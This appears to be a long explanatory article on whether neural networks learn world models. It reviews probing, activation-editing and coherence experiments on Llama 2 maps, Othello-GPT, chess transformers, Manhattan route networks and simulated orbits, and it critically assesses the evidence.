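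*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule makes the message longer, even if it ends up accurate.

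The researcher could also test her probes on towns she left out of the fitting, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with their places, so that memorised labels wouldn't help. But it isn't always obvious what to leave out. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes probes on number comparisons that scored 0.86 to 0.89 on an untrained language model. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers in them also appeared in the fitting data, so the probes had probably learned a value for each number.

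### Untrained networks

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared a network that designs molecules with an untrained copy of itself. Probes predicting how drug-like a molecule was scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained copy. For every property tested, probes on the untrained copy scored either higher than those on the trained network or at most 0.036 lower. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had clearly changed something that the probes couldn't detect.

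Comparing trained networks with untrained copies can also show which facts training makes easier to read out. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches. One probe classified each sketch as underconstrained (its parts could still move), well constrained or overconstrained. It scored 0.72 to 0.74 on the trained models, where 1 is perfect, and 0.68 to 0.69 on their untrained copies. Another probe identified the relation between two parts, such as parallel or tangent, and training raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22.

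Untrained baselines need checking too. In Zhang's study, probes on a random network scored about −1.2 on every fact in Breakout, including the game score, which a probe can read almost perfectly from the raw pixels. A random network usually preserves much more information than that. Results so far below zero suggest that the probes overfitted, so outperforming them means little.

### Maps from word counts

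Static word embeddings, which are learned in a much simpler way, offer a more troubling comparison for the maps in Llama 2. They give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) represented each of Gurnee and Tegmark's names by the average of its words' vectors, without running the names through a network, and fitted the same kind of linear probe. The probes still predicted the coordinates of new places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and the year of death of historical figures with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

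Places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", the names of American universities. Southern places were closer to "dengue". These are some of the more recognisable clues, and they narrow down a place's location only when combined.

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tested vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These reached 0.79 on coordinates and 0.80 on year of death, compared with about 0.89 and 0.82 for the smallest Llama 2 model on the same items. The comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because each is already matched to the right place or person and because the place names also came from Wikipedia.

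A probe can get a high R² on a world map without locating places precisely within their countries. Always guessing the average coordinates of a place's country would score about 0.96, higher than any of the Llama 2 models. Barenholtz also left out whole continents while fitting the probes, and every representation, including Llama 2's, then did worse than guessing the average. Leaving out one country, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, is an easier test because the probe is still fitted on neighbouring countries.

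*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for why word counts produce maps. Writers mention two places together more often when the places are close. The paper proves that if distance largely determines how often place names occur together, word embeddings will arrange the names like a map. It also finds similar arrangements in language models.

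The objection is less damaging than it first appears, because static embeddings are also trained on billions of words. They show that a rough map requires no layered processing of the name. They don't show that the map was already in the raw input, whereas the Breakout score can be read from the pixels themselves. Barenholtz claims only that decoding scores alone cannot distinguish a world model from word associations, not that language models lack world models.

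### What the controls leave standing

Llama 2's activations contain more geographic information than the word associations account for in these tests. The median error of locations predicted from the activations was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the Wikipedia article vectors. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything a linear function could predict from the country, and then whatever else the averaged word vectors could predict. A new probe on the remainder still put places within the same country in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. A richer form of word association might explain even this. For dates, almost no ordering within a century remained after the same treatment.

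The relations between parts of an engineering sketch also count as learned, in a limited sense. A more flexible program could recover them from the raw numbers about as well as the probes could from the trained models, so the input already contained the information. But training made it available to a linear function, which is what the *learned* condition in the previous section requires.

Artificial tasks give cleaner results. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained small transformers to follow a chain of links from one item to the next. Probes could read intermediate steps of the chain from the trained networks, but their accuracy on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance. With shuffled labels, accuracy never exceeded 0.19, where chance was 0.0625. Memorisation and the input format therefore can't explain the probes' success on the trained networks.

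### Failed probes and unused information

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. The ball is visible on a Breakout screen, yet the probe on raw pixels did worse than guessing the average. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports five cases in which even its nonlinear probes failed, but acknowledges that a larger probe might succeed.

A probe's success or failure at reading information doesn't show whether the network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image changed the model's answer. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same parts, but replacing their activations made almost no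 difference because the model had already gathered the count elsewhere.

Language models often give wrong answers even when a probe can read the right one from their activations. Liang and colleagues asked their eight models directly for the relation between two parts of a sketch. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.34, while the probes scored 0.68 to 0.73 on the same pairs. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples improved their answers substantially, so at least part of the problem was turning the information into an answer. An and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model correctly answered 4% of their English questions about relative position, compared with 49% for a Qwen model, although probes read the positions about equally well from both. Llama's score is so low that it may have failed to answer in the required format.

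More training does not necessarily close the gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examined the wrong answers of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, at different stages of training. In some cases, a probe identified the correct answer among six candidates, while the model gave that answer less than a one-in-six probability. These cases rose from 64 to 147 as training progressed, even though the model made fewer errors overall.

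Changing a network's activations can test whether it uses the information that a probe finds in them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the directions that carried a feature, removed them, and measured how much worse the model performed. Zhang pushed IRIS's activations along the directions that probes had found. Bigger pushes changed the network's predictions more, which Zhang takes as confirmation that IRIS uses these directions. But a bigger push in almost any direction will change a network's output more, and Zhang reports no random pushes for comparison. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball appeared at the position encoded in the edited activations.

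## Information that the network uses

A network uses a fact if changing that fact in its activations changes the output to match. This is the causal condition in the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. To test it, researchers must know what the output should become. This is hard for most text but easy for board games, where the rules determine which moves are legal in any position. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from small networks trained on records of games.

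In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li explains the reasoning with a story. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players then find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their board. This discovery is like a successful probe. Somebody later rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which is good evidence that it relies on the seeds.

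### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but one has to replay the game to find out which player holds each one.

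*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network learned to predict the next token without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 games between people.

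The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move highest 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen. The rate was 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. Only 0.02% of that copy's predictions were illegal.

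They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes had these error rates at the best layer of each network:

| Network | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The nonlinear probes did badly on the untrained network, so they were not simply computing the board from the moves on their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that training had produced a nonlinear representation of the board.

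### Changing one square

An invented test case shows what a successful edit should do. Suppose black opens at E3 and white replies at D3, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. It is black's turn, and the relevant part of the board looks like this:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | legal | legal | legal | legal | legal |
| **D** | | white | white | white | |
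| **E** | | black | black | black | |

If the disc at D5 were black, C6 would become illegal, because a disc there traps only D5. D2 would become legal, because D3 and D4 would lie between it and a black disc. The other four moves would stay legal. If the network uses the board, changing D5 to black in its activations should make D2 probable and C6 improbable.

To make such a change, Li, Hopkins and colleagues started from the nonlinear probe. Let x be the activation vector for the last move, B′ the altered board, and L the probe's error when B′ counts as the right answer. They repeatedly applied

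x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the step size. Training uses the same kind of step to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activations change. The researchers edited x after the fourth layer, let the next layer run, edited the result, and continued in this way to the last layer.

If N moves are legal on the altered board, the error count is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves, plus the number of legal moves missing from them. In the example, an edit with no effect would score two errors, because the illegal move C6 would be in the top five and the legal move D2 would not. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game can reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

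An edit that merely damaged the activations would produce illegal moves rather than the particular moves that had become legal. The network also can't have memorised replies to boards that never occur.

The same edit can show which squares matter for a prediction. The researchers changed each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the network had also learned some strategy.

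### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represented the board linearly after all. They examined the network trained on random games, but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, the best linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty".

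The square D5 shows why. It holds a white disc throughout the two moves in the example. After black's opening, white is about to move, so D5 is "mine". After white's reply, black is about to move, so D5 is "yours".

Suppose the activations contain a number m, which is 1 if the disc on D5 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose they also contain a number t, which is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a sum, am + bt + c, and this sum would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

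- Black discs occur at (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives c > 0.
- White discs occur at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0. Adding these gives c < 0.

No choice of weights satisfies both. A linear probe could still tell occupied squares from empty ones and guess the colour of each piece. About 47% of squares are empty on average, and half of the guesses about the rest would be correct, so the probe would be right about 74% of the time, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate the product, which is probably how the nonlinear probes succeeded.

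Their baseline linear probes, on an untrained network, scored only about 35%, although always choosing the most common state for each square at each step scored 61.8%. The baseline probes evidently fitted badly, as Zhang's did on a random network. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two sets of labels, because both sets of probes read the same trained network.

In hindsight, the new labels suit the task better. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A board labelled "mine" and "yours" is therefore enough to determine the legal moves, but one labelled black and white is enough only if you also know whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which move information between tokens, took information only from the current player's own moves or only from the opponent's.

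Linear probes also allow a simpler edit:

x ← x + αp

Here p is the probe's weight vector for the desired state of the square. In the example, the researcher would add the vector for "D5 is mine" at each layer, and D2 should then replace C6 among the likely moves. Adding the same vector on white's turn would push the representation of D5 towards a white disc, so a researcher who took the vector to mean "black" would get the opposite of what she wanted half the time.

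Across 1,000 cases, adding vectors to change a disc's colour reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding them to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. These results were at least as good as those of the gradient method. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting it for one such disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses that information too.

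In 2022, the representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way", but a year later researchers found that it was linear in the same network when they chose different variables. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto networks. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but Newton's law uses the squared distance. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong quantity, and most real data have no known rules that would suggest a better one.

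### Seven language models

These experiments used one small architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the same records. With the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates were higher, from 2.8% to 6.2%, when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary language often made the results worse.

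Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' representations. They ran the same games through two models and collected the activations of each model's final layer, F₁ and F₂. They fitted a linear map W to minimize ‖WF₁ − F₂‖ and measured the cosine similarity of the aligned vectors, which is 100% when two vectors point the same way. One version learned W from 1,000 games, with the two models' vectors paired by position. The other version, which had no such pairs, trained a separate network to identify which model a vector came from, adjusted W to make that network misclassify the vectors, and then refined the map. Across seven pairs of models, similarity ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%.

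Yuan and Søgaard seem wrong to consider this similarity in activations much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier experiments. The models they aligned had trained on only 20,000 games each. With that many random games, between 24% and 38% of the models' top moves were illegal, so models can have similar activations without having learned the rules well. The final layer also comes just before the output, so two models that predict similar moves will tend to have similar activations there, however they arrived at their predictions. Yuan and Søgaard showed that many kinds of language model can learn to play legally, but because they did not edit any activations, they added no evidence that the models use a board to do it.

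### Chess and the skill of the players

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the editing experiments to chess and to games between people. Earlier attempts to edit the Othello network trained on human games had given poor results, and Karvonen suspected that it had been trained on too few games. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess to predict the text of each game one character at a time.

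The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. All 100 games Karvonen sampled had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying old games. Following the Othello result, he fitted separate linear probes for white's and black's turns. On the larger network, the probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, choosing among 13 possibilities, compared with 74.7% on an untrained copy.

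To test whether the network used its internal representation of the board, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe vector from the activations, without changing the list of moves in the input. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they would be legal with the piece gone. The share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

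A network could do well on this test merely by no longer moving the deleted piece, because most of the illegal moves without the edit were moves of that piece. But Karvonen also checked the edited network's moves against the original board, where only 85.4% were legal. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only if the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the square the piece had occupied. This is better evidence that the edit changed the network's representation of the board and not just its preference for moving one piece. However, in an example that Karvonen shows, deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

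Games between people also reflect the players' skill, which helps to predict their next moves. A linear probe on the larger network could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy. Karvonen then averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a skill vector. Adding or subtracting it changed the larger network's score against Stockfish over 5,000 games:

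| Starting position | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence by itself, since many kinds of damage would make a network play worse chess. However, over 98% of the network's moves were still legal. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much harder to explain as damage. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves, the network predicts the kind of moves weak players would make. His skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

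### Activations that no real input produces

All of these experiments assume that an edited network still works in its normal way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an edit can break this assumption. Suppose a network's real activations all lie within a circle of radius 1, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible. An edit that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In tests on language models, three common kinds of edit all shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

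This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if the edit activates a part of the network that real inputs leave inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and an output of 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is 0 for every input, but would change the output if it were not 0. The third copies the input and passes it on. An input of 1 therefore gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, while an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and the output 3.

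A researcher now starts with the input 1 and replaces the part of the activations along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from the input 3. The activations become (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3. The edit worked through the second unit, which is never active in a real run, so it has not found where the network stores the input, even though it seems to have.

One check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeat the edit. In the example, only the second unit would remain, and since it is 0 for both inputs, the edit would do nothing. Another check is to compare the edit with replacing the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that in one of the 2023 experiments, a misleading direction reduced a model's preference for one name over another by 46.7%, while replacing all of that layer's activations gave a figure of −8%. It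 also mentions Wu and colleagues' reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then used a method that trains an edit to produce a desired answer, such as "she" instead of "he". When the planted pathways were the kind that drove single units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits on this pronoun task worked mostly through those pathways.

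Checking that edited activations look normal may not be enough to show that the network uses the information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. But on the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful edits. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, though only when the search excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Liu and Chen's check for such units can miss pathways whose units all stay within their normal range.

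This objection applies less to the Othello edits than to edits trained to produce a particular answer. The probes learned to predict the board, not the next move, although the researchers did choose the layers that gave the best results. The network also had to produce a whole set of legal moves, different in each case, which an idle pathway is unlikely to get right 1,000 times. The boards that no game can reach make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they also test the network outside the conditions of its normal use.

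### Edits that the network undoes

Li, Hopkins and colleagues had to edit several layers because a single edit often did not last. In one case they changed the represented disc at C4 after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. Later layers can still take information from the earlier moves, whose activations the researchers did not edit. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that information written by earlier layers remains in the residual stream or that the network repairs its own computation.

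The Gradient article claims that later layers can predict moves "solely based on the intervened internal activations". This claim is too strong if the next layer can undo the edit. Repeated edits show that the network responds to the altered board, but not that any single layer holds the only copy of the board. Repeated edits may also change the activations too much, as *MetaOthello* (2026) acknowledges about its own edits at every layer of similar networks.

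When Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, probes decoded the new board but the predicted moves still fitted the old one. The network needed some remaining layers to work out the new moves, so the edits to the last few layers did not simply write the desired moves into the output. In chess, Karvonen found that editing one layer worked nearly as well as editing several, if it was the right layer. In his smaller network, 85.5% of moves were legal after he edited only the fifth layer, compared with 90.4% after he edited several. Editing only the first layer gave 7.7%, below the 41.0% without any edit.

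### Influence without full control

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which Othello-GPT first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by applying their board probes and the network's final output step to every layer. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common towards the end of the game, and it persisted when they checked only the squares needed to make each move legal.

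Yet editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule about an empty square and its neighbours might often be enough. Other researchers have since found evidence that Othello networks rely on local rules. The board therefore influences the predicted moves, but it may not be the only influence.

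## One coherent model or many shortcuts

A network can use a fact about the world in one situation and ignore it in another, so using a fact is not enough to make its model coherent. If the model is coherent, the network should make the same predictions after any two inputs that lead to the same state, and what it learns about one should carry over to the other. Some networks may instead rely on shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answer in common cases without tracking the state.

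### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested for coherence using directions through Manhattan. They took pickup and dropoff points from real taxi rides, and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote each route as a list of tokens: the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as "north" or "southeast", and an end marker. Transformers then learned to predict the next token without access to the map.

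There were three sets of training routes. The first contained 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes on the final layer could usually identify the current intersection.

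The state here is the current intersection together with the destination. To test compression, which means treating different routes to one state alike, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They picked a state and two different routes of equal length that lead to it.
2. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one of the routes, keeping only turns with a probability above 1%.
3. They checked whether every turn in those continuations also had a probability above 1% after the other route. A single exception counted as a failure.

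The distinction test takes two different states and looks for the shortest continuations possible from one but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network's predictions reproduce. Precision is the share of differences in the network's predictions that are real.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
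|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the top two rows partly result from what those networks learned to do. A legal turn away from the destination is rare in a set of shortest routes, so a good predictor gives it a low probability and loses recall. With simulated traffic, the turns so far also contain clues about which streets were slow on that trip, so even an ideal predictor might treat two routes to the same corner differently.

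That explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks. It distinguished different states almost perfectly, but when two routes led to the same state, it allowed different continuations after them half the time. Testing only the next turn would have missed this failure, because the network's compression score on that test was 100%.

### Streets that do not exist

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They had the network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and fed the routes to an algorithm that keeps every intersection in its real position. The algorithm follows real streets as long as they fit the directions. When no real street fits, it adds a false street to whichever nearby intersection lets it follow the rest of the route furthest. Some streets on the finished map leave an intersection to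 the northwest but lead east, and others would need flyovers.

About a fifth of the routes were invalid. To test whether these were random slips by a network with a basically correct map, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate and ran the algorithm again. The new map was much closer to the real one, so random slips don't explain the false streets. However, the algorithm infers its map from the routes rather than reading it from the network. It assumes that all the routes come from one fixed map, and the network may not contain one.

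To see whether incoherence matters in practice, the researchers introduced detours. At each step, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one at a fixed rate, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Turns replaced | Shortest | Shortest with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
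| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Detours caused the two networks trained on efficient routes to fail, because their training data rarely included a car that was off course. The random-walk network coped with very frequent detours despite its strange map. Its score fell to 51% only when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. MIT's news article about the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, claims that detours caused all the navigation models to fail, which is misleading about the random-walk network.

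### Othello, seating plans and chess

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on recall, while the version trained on random games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal moves, 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the other network. In the MIT article, Vafa explains that random players also make the bad moves that champions avoid, so training on random games exposes a network to the full range of possibilities.

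Language models did badly on a simple version of the test. Each puzzle gave clues about how three people were seated in three seats, and the models had to judge whether a further statement was consistent with the clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, its judgments for the two sets matched on every sampled statement in only 21% of cases. The best of the eight models reached 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores may be a poor guide to how current models would do.

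Training on random games does not guarantee a coherent world model. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and had a program play white against each of them. On every turn, the program chose the legal move that maximized the probability the network gave to any single illegal reply. In ordinary tests, networks trained on the largest collections of games had made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But against this program, a network trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games. A similar network trained on 16 million games between people did so in just under 40% of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86% of games that began with 30 random moves by each side.

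A single illegal move proves that a network doesn't follow the rules in every position. The network may still have a nearly perfect internal model of the board, because an opponent that searches for errors can find even rare ones.

Balogh and Jelasity go further and argue that in most of their networks, the board that a probe reads plays no causal role in choosing a move. They chose white's moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. The network trained on human games then made illegal moves in about 6% of games, fewer than when white moved at random. About four fifths of those illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board, so that board was often accurate enough to rule out the move the network made.

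This seems to contradict Karvonen's success in changing a chess network's moves by editing its internal representation of the board. However, Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the network has already computed its move. The board representation there may be left over from earlier layers, as the failure of edits to Othello-GPT's late layers suggests.

### Learning a new task from a hundred examples

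A network might be coherent on the task it was trained for but not use the state for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests for this with an inductive bias probe. The probe measures a network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read activations. If a network organises its inputs by state, a label learned for one input should carry over to all other inputs with the same state.

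One of the test worlds is a line of five positions. A sequence starts at position 1, and each token means a step right (R), a step left (L) or no move. "R" and "R R L" therefore both end at position 2. The test has these steps:

1. Flip a coin for each state to label it 0 or 1.
2. Give 100 inputs the labels of their states, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
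4. Repeat with new labels and a new copy, 100 times in all.

Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m(x) be a fine-tuned copy's prediction. The two measures are averages over all the copies and over many pairs of inputs:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same prediction for inputs that lead to the same state. If position 2 has the label 1, a copy that learned this from "R" should also predict 1 for "R R L". D-IB measures whether the network distinguishes inputs that lead to different states. A copy that gives every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Because labels are assigned by coin flip, two different states share a label half the time, so even an ideal learner would have a D-IB of only about 0.5. The paper therefore rescales both measures so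 that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

On the five-position line, a transformer that always predicted legal moves scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer could evidently predict legal moves without tracking the position, since only the two ends of the line restrict movement.

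For Othello, the paper compared five kinds of network trained on 20 million games with copies that started fine-tuning from random weights:

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

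Training lowered D-IB in every case and didn't improve R-IB in the transformer. The paper concludes that these networks don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

Another experiment in the same paper showed that training on Othello games had taught the networks something about the board that carried over to new tasks, although the transformer's R-IB and D-IB scores would suggest the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about the board, such as whether it has more black discs than white ones. All five kinds of network did better on all three questions if they had first trained on Othello games. The transformer answered the question about black and white discs correctly 95.6% of the time with this training, compared with 75.4% when it started from random weights.

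The coin flips may explain the conflict, because they can give opposite labels to two boards that differ by a single disc. A network that represents each square separately will tend to treat such boards as similar, which lowers its D-IB even if it represents every square correctly. Counting discs suits that kind of representation much better.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The paper attributes the low D-IB scores to networks grouping boards by their legal next moves. Training on random games only rewards predicting those moves, and two different boards can allow exactly the same ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

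To test this explanation, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. The other four networks were also worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. The same pattern appeared on the five-position line, where the three middle positions allow the same moves.

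This is evidence of only partial grouping, since a network that did not distinguish between such boards would score about zero. Boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways. Comparing pairs that differ in the same number of squares would show how much the legal moves contribute.

### Orbits without gravity

In the best-known experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the researchers trained a transformer to predict the next positions of the planets and the sun in simulated solar systems. They simulated 10 million systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The transformer had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens.

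The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and the sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them sensible. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When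 a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The five formulas show that the network had no consistent law of force. They don't quite show that it behaved as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample, which is how the paper describes it. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set. If no simple formula describes a network's predictions, a search is likely to return a different bad formula for each random sample.

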